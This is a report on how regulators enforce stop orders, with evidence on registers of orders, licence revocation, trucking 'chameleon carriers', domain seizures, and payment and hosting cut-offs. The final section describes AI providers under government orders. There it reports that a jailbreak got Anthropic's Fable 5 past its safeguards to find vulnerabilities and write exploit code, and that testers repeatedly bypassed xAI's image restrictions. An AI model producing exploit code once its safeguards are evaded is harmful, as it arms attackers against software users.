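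Two consumer groups replied that the orders were scattered across many agencies and that a central list would help officials spot patterns. They also thought publication would deter violations, but offered no data. That lack of data is a weak argument for abolition, because a central list is one of the few ways to find out how often companies reoffend.

Even in 2024, the CFPB did not expect many consumers to consult the register when choosing a lender. It would probably have been more useful to officials, who could have used it to recognise companies that another office had already sanctioned. OSHA's offices seem to have failed to recognise such companies.

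The first companies had to register by 14 January 2025. On 11 April, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that missed later deadlines, and on 29 October it abolished the register with immediate effect. By then, about 250 companies had opened accounts and about 110 had registered an order, while the CFPB had originally expected between 1,550 and 7,752 companies to register. The shortfall is weak evidence of how many companies were under orders, because they had less reason to register once enforcement looked unlikely. The notice of abolition was still on the CFPB website in July 2026. Nobody has been able to test whether the register would have reduced repeat violations.

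### When publicity fails or backfires

Publicity does little to drive customers away if they want what the regulator has banned. Someone looking for a tobacco product that the FDA has told shops to stop selling might use a list of offending shops to find it. Attention can also attract users to an online service, as when visits to one forum surged after an attempt to disrupt it. A regulator can reduce this risk by naming the firm and describing the banned function without linking to it or explaining how to reach it.

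Publicity is also weak against a firm with no reputation to protect. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that restaurants had a stronger incentive to stay clean when more of their customers came back. Some franchised restaurants benefited from their chain's reputation while doing less to maintain it. An online shop that sells to strangers and can easily change its web address has even less to lose. Naming its owners may work better if they have other businesses that depend on their reputation.

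Some firms gain support by defying a regulator. Uber turned its dispute with New York's mayor into a campaign among its users, and a published order would give such a company something to campaign against. *Effects of disclosure on business compliance* (2007) warns that disclosure can lead to defiance if it stigmatises a company too heavily, but the article offers a framework and does not measure how often this happens.

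Public criticism from a regulator can sometimes help. After four workers died at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, personally criticised the company's safety systems in a 2015 press release. Michaels told Safety+Health that DuPont's chief executive came to see him as a result. But DuPont is a large company with a valuable brand, where we would expect criticism to work. A start-up trying to look rebellious might welcome the same press release.

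### Orders, test results and compliance

When a regulator publishes an order, other firms learn what the regulator forbids, and customers and competitors can report a service that should have stopped. This can raise the chance of detecting a violation even if customers keep buying the service. But the order is evidence only of what the firm was doing when the regulator issued it.

Test results, such as hygiene scores, are more useful when a firm may bring a service back after fixing a fault. But letter grades can hide violations. About 81% of the Las Vegas inspections that found violations still ended in an A, so customers never saw most violations. Makofske suggests publishing the numerical score, which would expose every violation that carries demerits. Even a detailed score can mislead customers if it is old.

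The public cannot learn from an order or a test result whether a firm has stopped. The CFPB planned to publish the orders but not the executives' individual statements about compliance, so readers could not have distinguished a company that had reformed from one that was still breaking the law. The Hill also reported in 2024 that the CFPB had not set up a way for companies to appeal or get off the list.

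The regulator could publish the date and result of its latest check next to each stop order. A firm that had stopped would then lose its clean entry if it resumed, and its business partners could see that it had. The regulator would have to keep checking, and it should let a firm dispute a finding before it is published, because a false report of defiance could lead customers and the firm's bank to drop a firm that had obeyed.

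## Revoking the licence and blocking return under a new name

Revocation ends a firm's lawful right to trade, so a firm that needs its licence cannot ignore the loss, even if it can afford fines or has no reputation for bad publicity to damage. The threat of revocation deters a firm from resuming one banned service because it could lose its income from everything else it does under the licence. Revocation can also stop the firm from operating if police, insurers or customers refuse to let it trade without a licence.

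Suppose the firm in the earlier example also earns 200,000 euros a day from other services under the same licence. Losing the licence for 100 days would cost it 20 million euros, far more than the 2.5 million it can expect to make from the banned service before the regulator catches it. But if the owners could get a new licence under another name within a week, they would lose only 1.4 million euros, and resuming the banned service would be profitable again.

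Revocation therefore works only if the firm needs the licence, someone checks for it, and the owners cannot easily get another. The most detailed evidence of what happens when owners can easily get a new licence comes from American bus and trucking companies.

### The crash near Sherman

On 8 August 2008, a bus carrying pilgrims crashed through the guardrail of a bridge near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people and injuring 15. A front tyre had lost its tread. The tyre was recapped, meaning that new tread had been put on an old tyre, and federal rules forbid recapped tyres on a bus's front wheels.

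GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2009) describes how a company came back after the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which registers truck and bus companies that cross state lines, ordered it out of service. In May 2008, inspectors cited the company for 20 violations, including letting someone drive before a drug test had come back negative. FMCSA declared the company unfit in June. That same month, a new company registered at the same address and used two of the same drivers.

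The new company ran the bus before it had permission to carry passengers. It still had to prove that it was insured and name someone to receive legal papers. FMCSA ordered the company off the road the day after the crash.

At the time, the owner of a banned company could apply online using the same business name, address, phone number and officers, and FMCSA had no process for detecting the match. Better screening might have kept the new company from getting permission to operate, but it would not have stopped a company that was already running buses without permission. Roadside inspectors were responsible for stopping those companies.

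### Twenty bus companies that came back

Congress asked GAO how many other bus companies had done the same. Its investigators compared companies that registered in fiscal years 2007 and 2008 with companies that FMCSA had ordered out of service. They looked for exact matches in at least two of these categories: company name, owner or officer, address, phone, mobile and fax numbers, vehicle identification numbers, and drivers' names.

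GAO found 20 bus companies that had probably re-entered, about 9% of the roughly 220 that FMCSA had ordered out of service in those two years. The true figure was almost certainly higher, because exact matching misses typing errors, abbreviations and false names. The two addresses in the Sherman case, for example, did not match exactly because one left out "RD". GAO also had data only on vehicles and drivers that had been in a crash or an inspection.

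Many of the owners made little effort to hide. One Texas company returned under the Spanish translation of its old name, with the same address and phone number. A Los Angeles company operated from a shop that still had the old company's brochures on the counter. Another Texas owner registered the new business in a daughter's name, which was harder to detect because she was a real person with no record of her own.

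All 20 were linked to companies that FMCSA had fined for safety problems shortly before ordering them out of service. The fines were often small, and several companies lost the right to operate because they had not paid a few thousand dollars. GAO concluded that the owners had re-entered to avoid the fines and the cost of fixing their safety problems, though none of the six owners its investigators managed to interview admitted this.

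Several owners also started the new company before the order against the old one. In Arkansas the gap was about three months, and the company with the Spanish name registered 13 days before the order took effect. A regulator that looks for re-entry only after revoking a licence will miss these companies, so it should start looking when it opens the case.

FMCSA had already caught six of the 20 by the time of the investigation. Five others were still operating in May 2009, and two of those had received a satisfactory safety rating, probably because the inspectors did not know about the earlier companies.

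### Signs of re-entry among truckers

Three years later, GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) extended the search to the whole industry, including the freight companies that make up most of it. GAO compared about 326,000 companies that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every company registered since 1974. It flagged a new company if its details closely matched those of an older one that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine or an out-of-service order. Even a company that matched an older one on six details was not flagged if the older one had a clean record.

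The share of applicants who were flagged rose only from 1.5% in 2005 to 1.7% in 2010. The number flagged rose more, from 759 to 1,136, mostly because the total number of applicants grew by a third.

A flagged company may not be a case of re-entry, because owners may set up a new company after a divorce or a move, and two strangers can choose the same business name. GAO tested for this by comparing older companies that had a motive to disappear with those that did not. If every match were innocent, both groups should match new applicants equally often. Those with a motive matched about twice as often, so at least some of the matches were not innocent. But if innocent matches are equally common in both groups, about half of the flagged companies could be innocent.

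Flagged companies had more crashes and fines than other new applicants between registration and the end of 2010:

| | Flagged applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| In a crash that killed or injured someone | 18% | 6% |
| Fined by FMCSA | 6% | 2% |
| Ordered out of service | 7% | 11% |

Crashes involving the flagged companies killed 217 people. But the threefold difference in crashes probably overstates how much more dangerous these companies were per mile. GAO did not exclude applicants that never started operating, and thousands of new applicants leave the industry soon after applying. A business that has only changed its name already has trucks and customers, so it probably drives more than a newcomer.

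Despite their crashes, flagged companies were less likely to be ordered out of service, perhaps because their owners knew from experience how to pass an audit. Whatever the reason, FMCSA's ordinary checks were not concentrated on these companies.

### Screening before the licence is granted

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began screening every company that applied to carry passengers for hire, and in 2009 it added household movers. A computer compares each application with the records of companies that have performed poorly since 2003. Staff then look for other links, for example by searching state company filings for owners the applicant did not mention. If they suspect re-entry, they write to the applicant for an explanation and dismiss the application if they get no reply within 20 days.

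FMCSA also planned to accept near matches, so that "Maple Ln." would match "Maple Lane". Looser matching catches more disguised firms but flags more innocent ones. Shared vehicles are a useful clue because a bus is harder to replace than a phone number, though a new firm may have bought the bus used. Applicants did not have to list their vehicles, so FMCSA often had no vehicles to compare until an inspection or a crash.

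Between August 2008 and May 2011, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) screened 5,777 applicants. It approved 56% and rejected 24%, and another 10% withdrew. These figures do not show how many were trying to re-enter, because FMCSA also rejected applicants that did not answer its letters or were unfit for other reasons.

The remaining 527 applicants, all movers, switched to applying as freight companies, which FMCSA did not screen. Officials believed that some did so to avoid the screening. Freight companies made up 94% of the companies that GAO had flagged. GAO estimated that FMCSA could screen the flagged freight companies too by adding two or three specialists to its team of six.

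FMCSA can block a renamed company more easily before granting it permission than afterwards, because the burden of proof shifts. An applicant must show that it is fit, and FMCSA can refuse if it has unanswered doubts. Once it has granted permission, FMCSA has to prove that the new company is a continuation of the old one. That required evidence from tax records, payrolls and customer lists, and some states set a very high standard of proof. Even when officials succeeded, the fine for evading the rules was only $200 to $500 for a first violation.

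Screening cannot catch a company that never applies, so someone also has to check licences on the road. A federal programme let states refuse to register vehicles belonging to companies under an out-of-service order, but charter buses were exempt and, according to GAO, only 25 states could refuse registration automatically in 2009.

### Tying the new company to the old one

FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) made it easier to act against companies that had already returned. Under this rule, officials can order a company out of service if its owners or managers used a new identity or an affiliated company to avoid an order, a fine or a bad safety record. They can also merge the two companies' records, so the new company inherits the old one's violations.

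Officials consider 13 factors when deciding whether one company continues another. These include shared owners, managers, addresses, vehicles, drivers, insurance and customers, as well as the dates when one company closed and the other opened. No single factor is decisive, so an owner cannot prevent officials from linking the two companies just by changing the name.

Safety campaigners wanted FMCSA to ignore the owner's intentions, which are hard to prove, and consider only whether the change had resulted in evasion. Truckers' representatives wanted intent to count most. FMCSA kept intent as one of the 13 factors and said it would check an owner's stated business reason against the other evidence. This protects owners who sell a company for ordinary reasons, but it makes cases slower to prepare.

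An order takes effect after 21 days. If the company appeals within 15 days, it can keep operating until FMCSA decides, unless the official hearing the appeal finds good cause to enforce the order sooner. FMCSA expected the rule to put fewer than 50 companies a year out of service. GAO had flagged 1,136 applicants in 2010. Even if half of them were innocent, the rule could stop only a small share of the rest.

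The rule also closed a loophole in how FMCSA counted repeat offences. Some companies had argued that they could end a case by paying the full fine without admitting the violation, so it would not count against them later. FMCSA worried that rich companies would treat such fines as a cost of doing business. Only six companies had tried this between 2008 and 2011, so the change mattered mainly for future cases.

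### New checks in 2026

Fourteen years later, the problem was still serious enough that lawmakers introduced several bills. In February 2026, a deadly truck crash in Indiana exposed a network of fraudulent trucking companies, FreightWaves reported in *Congress looks to fight 'chameleon carrier' trucking networks*. The industry calls a company that returns under a new identity a "chameleon carrier".

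On 19 May 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation launched a new registration system called Motus. Applicants previously needed little more than an email address, a name and a physical address. They must now show government identification and have their faces scanned, and an outside service checks that the business is real, according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The department promised that this would stop fraud "dead in its tracks", but it has not reported any results yet.

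Face scans should make it much harder for an owner to register under an invented name. They will not help much when a relative applies, as the Texas owner's daughter did, unless officials also find out who controls the business and supplies its vehicles.

The proposed SAFE Act would also require a new GAO study of re-entry and an automated tool to flag suspicious applications. *Young, Kim Introduce SAFE Act to Crack Down on "Chameleon Carriers"* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, explains that staff would still make the final decisions and that applicants could appeal if the tool flagged them wrongly. The House version, introduced in February, was still with a subcommittee when the Senate version was introduced in July, according to Transport Topics' *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers*.

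The REVOKE Act, introduced in September, would let the Secretary of Transportation immediately deactivate the federal identification numbers of companies that operate without a valid registration (Office of Congressman Dave Taylor, *Congressman Taylor, Figures Introduce REVOKE Act to Crack Down on Chameleon Carriers*, 2026). Deactivation would give roadside inspectors a clearer signal, but they would still have to stop the truck.

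### When people move and the company stays behind

A person responsible for misconduct can return without starting a new company by taking a job with another licensed firm. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used regulators' public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as regulatory sanctions and customer complaints that ended in a payment.

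About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less and employed more advisers with similar records.

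The new employers could have looked up these records, so ignorance probably does not explain the hiring. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check. A register for screening applicants therefore has little effect on employers who do not mind what is in the records. The study mostly shows what happens when an employer dismisses someone who can still lawfully work in the industry, and it does not measure the effect of a ban, which would make the next job unlawful.

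Trucking regulators have partly extended enforcement from companies to the people who run them. Under FMCSA's *Patterns of Safety Violations by Motor Carrier Management* (2014), a for-hire company can lose its registration if it gives a controlling role to someone who has shown "egregious disregard" for safety rules. This gives the next employer a reason to care about a manager's past. The rule also covers owners who run several companies at once to hide violations.

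### Uber's licence in London

Large firms are easier to identify than small bus companies but much harder to shut down. Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxi and minicab operators, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. It said Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold one, citing how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. TfL was also concerned about Greyball, software that could be used to stop officials from seeing the normal app.

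Uber appealed, and the law allowed it to keep operating in the meantime. When a magistrate heard the case in June 2018, Uber accepted that TfL's decision had been right. By then it had changed how it reported crimes and appointed independent directors to its British board. The magistrate granted a 15-month licence with conditions, compared with the five years that operators can normally receive.

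In November 2019, TfL again refused to renew Uber's licence. It had found that unauthorised drivers could upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts, and that passengers had taken at least 14,000 trips with someone other than the driver shown in the app. Uber appealed again and kept operating. In September 2020, another magistrate found that Uber was now fit and proper to hold a licence and granted it one for 18 months.

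Passengers could therefore use Uber lawfully throughout both disputes. TfL never stopped Uber from operating, but the threat of losing its licence seems to have worked as a deterrent. Uber had to persuade a court that it had reformed or lose one of its most important markets. Its new chief executive had also promised to change the company's culture, so TfL does not deserve all the credit. The account fraud also showed that the first round of reforms had left serious gaps.

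Short licences were probably as important as the refusals. A firm with a five-year licence can relax after winning an appeal, but Uber had to prove itself again within 15 months. A short licence puts the burden of proof on the firm, as screening does with a new applicant, and the regulator doesn't have to build a revocation case from scratch.

### Shops with no licence to lose

New York State legalised recreational cannabis in 2021, but the first licensed shop in New York City did not open until the end of 2022. In the meantime, unlicensed shops spread across the city. The state could not threaten to revoke licences that these shops had never held, and their owners could treat fines as a business expense or not pay them.

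In spring 2024, a new state law allowed the city to act against the premises. Sheriff's officers could inspect a shop and immediately padlock it for up to a year without a court order. The city began padlocking shops in May and reported closing more than 1,000 by the autumn.

Sealing is a form of incapacitation because it stops a shop from trading at that address. However, the owner keeps their suppliers and customers and may be able to rent another shop nearby. The seal also expires. The number of shops the sheriff has sealed therefore doesn't show how many owners left the business. Similarly, the Kenyan government closed many unlicensed clinics without reducing the total number of patients who used such clinics.

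Landlords may be easier to deter than shopkeepers because they cannot move the building. If a landlord loses rent for a year or faces a fine for knowingly letting to an unlicensed shop, the next unlicensed shop may have a harder time finding premises. The supply of legal licences also matters, because an owner who cannot get one has no lawful business to lose.

In October 2024, a judge in Queens ruled that the fast closure procedure had denied one shop due process, because the sheriff could keep a shop shut even after a hearing officer had recommended reopening it. A hearing after a closure protects a business only if the result is binding. The city appealed the ruling.

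### Why regulators seldom revoke a large firm's licence

About 80% of the trucking companies that FMCSA oversees have six vehicles or fewer, according to GAO. When one of them closes, its customers can usually hire another. Uber, by contrast, had about 3.5 million passengers and 40,000 drivers in London when TfL first refused to renew its licence, and more than half a million people quickly signed a petition against the decision. Barry and Pollman's phrase "too big to ban" fits the difficulty of shutting down such a large company, although TfL did try.

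Revocation can hurt people who did nothing wrong. The residents of a closed nursing home have to move, which can endanger them, and this may be one reason American officials rarely tried to exclude homes from public insurance programmes. Employees also suffer. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2002 it was convicted of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and gave up its right to audit public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

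Officials are cautious about revoking a licence because a mistaken fine can be refunded, but a firm that has lost its customers and staff may never recover. They may also depend on the firm for information or fear an expensive lawsuit against its better-paid lawyers.

If firms notice that a regulator is reluctant to revoke licences, the threat of revocation stops deterring them. Ayres and Braithwaite made this argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), warning that a regulator whose only strong power is revocation will often find it politically impossible to use except against extraordinary offenders. They recommended a range of sanctions that starts with persuasion and warnings and rises through penalties to suspension and revocation. Firms should then comply early because they can see that each refusal will bring a harsher sanction.

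When many people depend on a firm, regulators can make the later steps more believable by making them less destructive. They could bar the firm from taking new customers, which limits its growth without cutting off existing users. They could also suspend only its permission to offer the banned service, provided customers can't get the same thing through its other services. Before revoking the whole licence, they could arrange for competitors to take over essential customers, much as officials find new places for residents before closing a nursing home.

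These measures take preparation, and a regulator that waits until a firm has defied an order may not have time for it. Requiring large firms to file a plan for an orderly shutdown when they receive or renew a licence would help, and would also remove one of a defiant firm's best arguments, that shutting it down would harm the public.

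## Shutting down an online service

A banned website may need only a new address to return, while a banned trucking company that returns under a new name still needs trucks, drivers and insurance. The website's owner can get a new address within hours. But an online service also depends on other companies, and officials can ask or order them to cut it off.

| Cut-off point | Who can act | What it stops | Main weakness |
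|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | The company that registers the address | Visits to the usual address | A new address is cheap |
| Hosting and protection | Companies that run the servers, carry the traffic or shield the site from attacks | The service itself | The owner may find another supplier |
| Payment | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Sales | It does little to a free service |
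| App store | The store's operator | New downloads | Installed copies and the website may still work |
| Access by users | Internet service providers | Visits from one country | The service stays online elsewhere |

These companies are often easier to reach than the service's owner, who may be anonymous or abroad. Researchers have measured the effects of intervening at most of these points, but none of the studies below tested removal from an app store.

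### Seizing web addresses

Some of the best evidence on how fast services return comes from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers need little technical skill and can buy a month of unlimited attacks for about $20. Running such a service is illegal in most countries.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of seizures in an operation by American, British and Dutch police. In the first wave, in December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. Police also arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. The second wave came in May 2023. Some of the researchers had helped police track and rank the services. The team also ran the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so it could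 count the people who still tried to visit.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Average time to return | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Fell by about 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No significant change |

Nine of the 11 services had already returned after the first wave, so in the second wave police were mostly dealing with unusually persistent owners. The higher return rate in the second wave therefore does not mean that seizures had stopped working.

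The measured return rate for the first wave could also be too low. Of the 23 services counted as not returning, two openly gave up and the other 21 went quiet. The researchers looked for new addresses in the services' public chat channels, so they could have missed an owner who started again under an unrelated name.

The owners found it much easier to reopen their websites than to win back their customers. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, yet the reopened sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. The second wave cut visits to the reopened sites by another 70%, though traffic recovered within about two weeks.

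Attacks recovered even though the seized services had not. Two major sellers, which accounted for over half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both waves, and smaller new services made up for the lost supply. Many customers also knew of other services, since about a quarter of the internet connections that reached a seized site also tried at least one other. Counting only visits to the seized services would have made the seizures look like a large and lasting success, but attacks, which are closer to the harm police wanted to prevent, fell for six weeks at most. Even that fall may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

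The FBI had seized 15 similar websites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at two internet providers and at a large exchange where networks pass traffic to each other. Attack sellers often use other people's poorly secured servers to magnify their attacks. After the seizure, traffic to one common type of these servers fell by more than 70% at the exchange. But the attack traffic reaching victims and the number of systems attacked did not fall significantly. The servers were still online, so other attackers could use them.

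One of the seized services was running at a new address within three days and was already among the million most popular websites. Vu and colleagues cite another study, by Collier and others, that did find fewer attacks after the 2018 seizure, but only for a few weeks. The two studies measured attacks differently, and neither found a lasting reduction.

### Withdrawing hosting and protection

Kiwi Farms is an online forum known for organised harassment. In August 2022, one of its members falsely told police in Canada that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She campaigned to persuade the forum's suppliers to drop it. On 3 September, Cloudflare, which had protected the site from denial-of-service attacks for years, withdrew its service. Other protection companies followed, and several of the largest network operators stopped carrying the forum's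 traffic.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied all the forum's public posts and estimates of its web traffic. Visits rose by about half immediately after Cloudflare's decision, and the number of visitors rose by 85%, probably because the publicity made people curious.

Within a day, the main address received less than half of all visits, and most of the rest went to an address the forum had previously abandoned. When suppliers cut off that address too, visitors moved to others. The forum's traffic stopped completely twice, for about a week each time, in September and October. By late October, nearly all its traffic was back at the main address, at about half the previous volume.

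Posts and active users also fell by about half. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed, and nearly 1,500 new members joined. For the first few weeks, the new members' posts scored as more toxic than existing members' posts. The study had no data on harassment outside the forum, so it could not show whether the victims were any safer.

Two things helped the forum recover. Its owner had the technical skill to replace lost suppliers and eventually hosted it through another company he had founded. The campaigners also lost interest, going from nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day in August to almost none by the time the forum first went silent.

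The suppliers acted under their own contracts, so this case did not test a stop order. Vu and colleagues doubt that a series of court orders against suppliers would work better, because each time the forum moved, a government agency would have to find out where it had gone and return to court. That could take months, whereas the suppliers had acted within days. However, a court can also give orders to the owner personally and punish disobedience. The researchers think cutting off a service's suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also arrest, restrain or deter the people who keep the service running.

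Advance notice can also make a cut-off useless. In 2021, the company that registered the forum's web address dropped the forum as a customer but gave it 14 days to find another registrar. The forum moved without any disruption.

### Blocking one site or many

A government that cannot enforce its orders against a foreign website can order internet service providers to block it, as some have done with the chatbot Grok. In 2012, British courts ordered the six largest providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, a major piracy website. The courts added 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

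*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied the browsing records of British internet users around the time of each set of blocks. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the study compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who rarely or never had.

The blocks in 2012, 2013 and 2014 each cut visits to the blocked sites by at least 80%. But after the 2012 block, users of The Pirate Bay went to other piracy sites, and their use of legal streaming services showed no lasting increase. After the 2013 and 2014 blocks, affected users visited paid streaming services 7–12% more. After the 2014 blocks, they also visited unblocked piracy sites less.

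Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites works better than blocking one because users then have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how to use it and risk downloading malicious software. If only one site is blocked, they probably already know another.

However, the legal alternatives changed along with the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people had a much better legal option by 2014. *From Bootleg to Binge* studied Brazil, where police shut down the country's most popular piracy site in 2015. Affected users made 20% more visits to other piracy streaming sites, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Removing a single site can therefore increase legal use, at least when that site dominates the market and people have a legal alternative.

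The film industry has a financial interest in these results. In an earlier version of the British study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclosed that their research programme received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they said the work was independent.

Whether a shutdown removes pirated files or only links to them may matter as much as how many sites officials block. One study reviewed by Danaher and colleagues found that shutting down Megaupload, which stored huge numbers of pirated files on its own servers, increased digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5–8.5%. But shutting down Kino.to, a German site that mainly linked to files stored elsewhere, did not increase legal viewing, and new link sites soon replaced it. Replacing Megaupload would have meant uploading the files again, while a new link site could point to files that were still online.

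### Cutting off payments

Bank accounts are also hard to replace. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 networks of illegal online sellers for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. It completed 429 test purchases and, with help from card issuers, traced the payments to only 30 banks.

A seller could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks. Banks often hold back about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account could therefore also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars.

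By late 2011, owners of affected brands were making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The networks traced each account to its bank and could fine a bank that kept serving the seller. Most of the accounts named in complaints went out of use within 30 days. Researchers then checked what happened at the next attempt to buy from the same seller, and compared this with accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint.

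| Next purchase from the seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were therefore effective at cutting sellers off from their banks, but most sellers found another bank. The share of sellers from whom investigators could make no later purchase was only slightly higher after a complaint, and some of those purchases may have failed because sellers had learned to recognise investigators.

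The results were better for counterfeit software. For six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, no later purchase succeeded, compared with four of 32 medicine accounts. These numbers are small, but messages between sellers support the finding. One seller wrote that all the software networks had closed. A large software company had pursued every network and complained about each new account, so a seller that found a new bank could expect to lose it too. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable.

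A seller that loses a payment method can also lose customers. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) used the leaked database of vDOS, which sold denial-of-service attacks and stopped taking regulated payments after efforts to cut off its access to PayPal. They found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

Payment cut-offs do much less damage to services that do not depend on sales. Kiwi Farms members did not have to buy anything to post, and the site's activity kept growing after Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all banned it in 2016.

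### What made disruption last

Officials need to act again quickly when a service returns. Suppose a website comes back 19 hours after each seizure, which was the median in the first police wave. If officials then need 30 days to get each new court order, the site will be offline less than 3% of the time. If they need only 24 hours, it will be offline about 44% of the time. Customers may give up on such an unreliable service, even though its owner can always bring it back.

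A court could save time by issuing one order that also covers new addresses of the same service. Officials would then need to prove only that the service was the same, without proving again that it was illegal. The owner of a wrongly blocked site would need a quick way to challenge the decision.

Cutting off several of a service's suppliers at once should also work better than cutting them off one at a time. Kiwi Farms lost its suppliers over almost two months and could look for a replacement after each loss. If it had lost its hosting, protection against attacks and web addresses on the same day, the owner would have had to replace them all at once. This is an inference from one case, and the owner was skilled enough that the forum might have recovered anyway.

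Owners are more likely to quit if they expect the pressure to continue. After the first wave of police action, one seller of attacks wrote that its income was risky and could not last because more was coming. The software sellers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about their banks. An owner who believes the authorities will act only once has good reason to wait a few days and reopen.

Reducing demand can help too. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for denial-of-service attacks that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues describe, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, so a warning campaign has to run for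 as long as the demand lasts.

### Criminal sellers and registered companies

Most services in these studies were illegal businesses with few assets and owners who tried to stay hidden. A registered company, however, has staff, investors, contracts and a bank account in its own name. A regulator can fine it, and a court can hold its managers in contempt, so officials may never need to involve its suppliers. The 52% return rate is therefore a poor guide to how often registered companies resume a service after a stop order.

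Registered companies, like criminal sellers, can resume a service quickly. A company that obeys a stop order usually keeps its servers and software, so it may be able to restart the service in minutes, faster than a criminal seller that needs a new web address. Daily remote checks are therefore as important for a registered company as for a criminal seller.

A change of address would probably hurt an established company even more than it hurt the attack sellers, who lost 80–90% of their visits despite using similar addresses and telling customers where to find them. A company with a famous brand would have much more to lose by concealing its identity under a new name, and its business customers and investors would want to know who they were dealing with. A small start-up with few assets and an unknown brand is closer to the sellers in these studies.

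Cutting off payments is a powerful measure against registered companies, but it can do too much damage, because a company that loses its bank account cannot pay its staff or run its lawful services. A regulator could instead ask payment companies to refuse charges only for the banned service, if they can identify those charges. Refusing charges would have little effect on a service that is free or funded by advertising.

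Whether a regulator can shut down a service by cutting off its hosting depends on who owns the servers. A small company that rents them can go offline as soon as the supplier withdraws them. A large company may own its data centres, in which case the regulator has to rely on penalties against the company or on blocking users' access.

If several lawful companies offer the same harmful function and a regulator stops only one of them, many of its users may switch to the others, just as users switched between piracy sites. The company that obeys then loses business to its competitors, which gives it another reason to resume. The regulator should therefore investigate close substitutes when it issues the order, and measure the harm across the whole market as well as at the company it has stopped.

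## What AI providers did when told to stop

Few AI providers have received a stop order, so the evidence on how they respond comes from individual cases. Four of the best documented involve Anthropic, xAI, Clearview AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI switched off their services quickly and brought them back lawfully. xAI kept its image tool running with new restrictions, which testers repeatedly got past. Clearview never showed European regulators that it had stopped collecting photographs of people's faces.

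### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive software security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its older models available. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE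 Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could do the same.

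Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasons. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

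Some outsiders were also critical. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* called it odd that the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. It also quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, as saying the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

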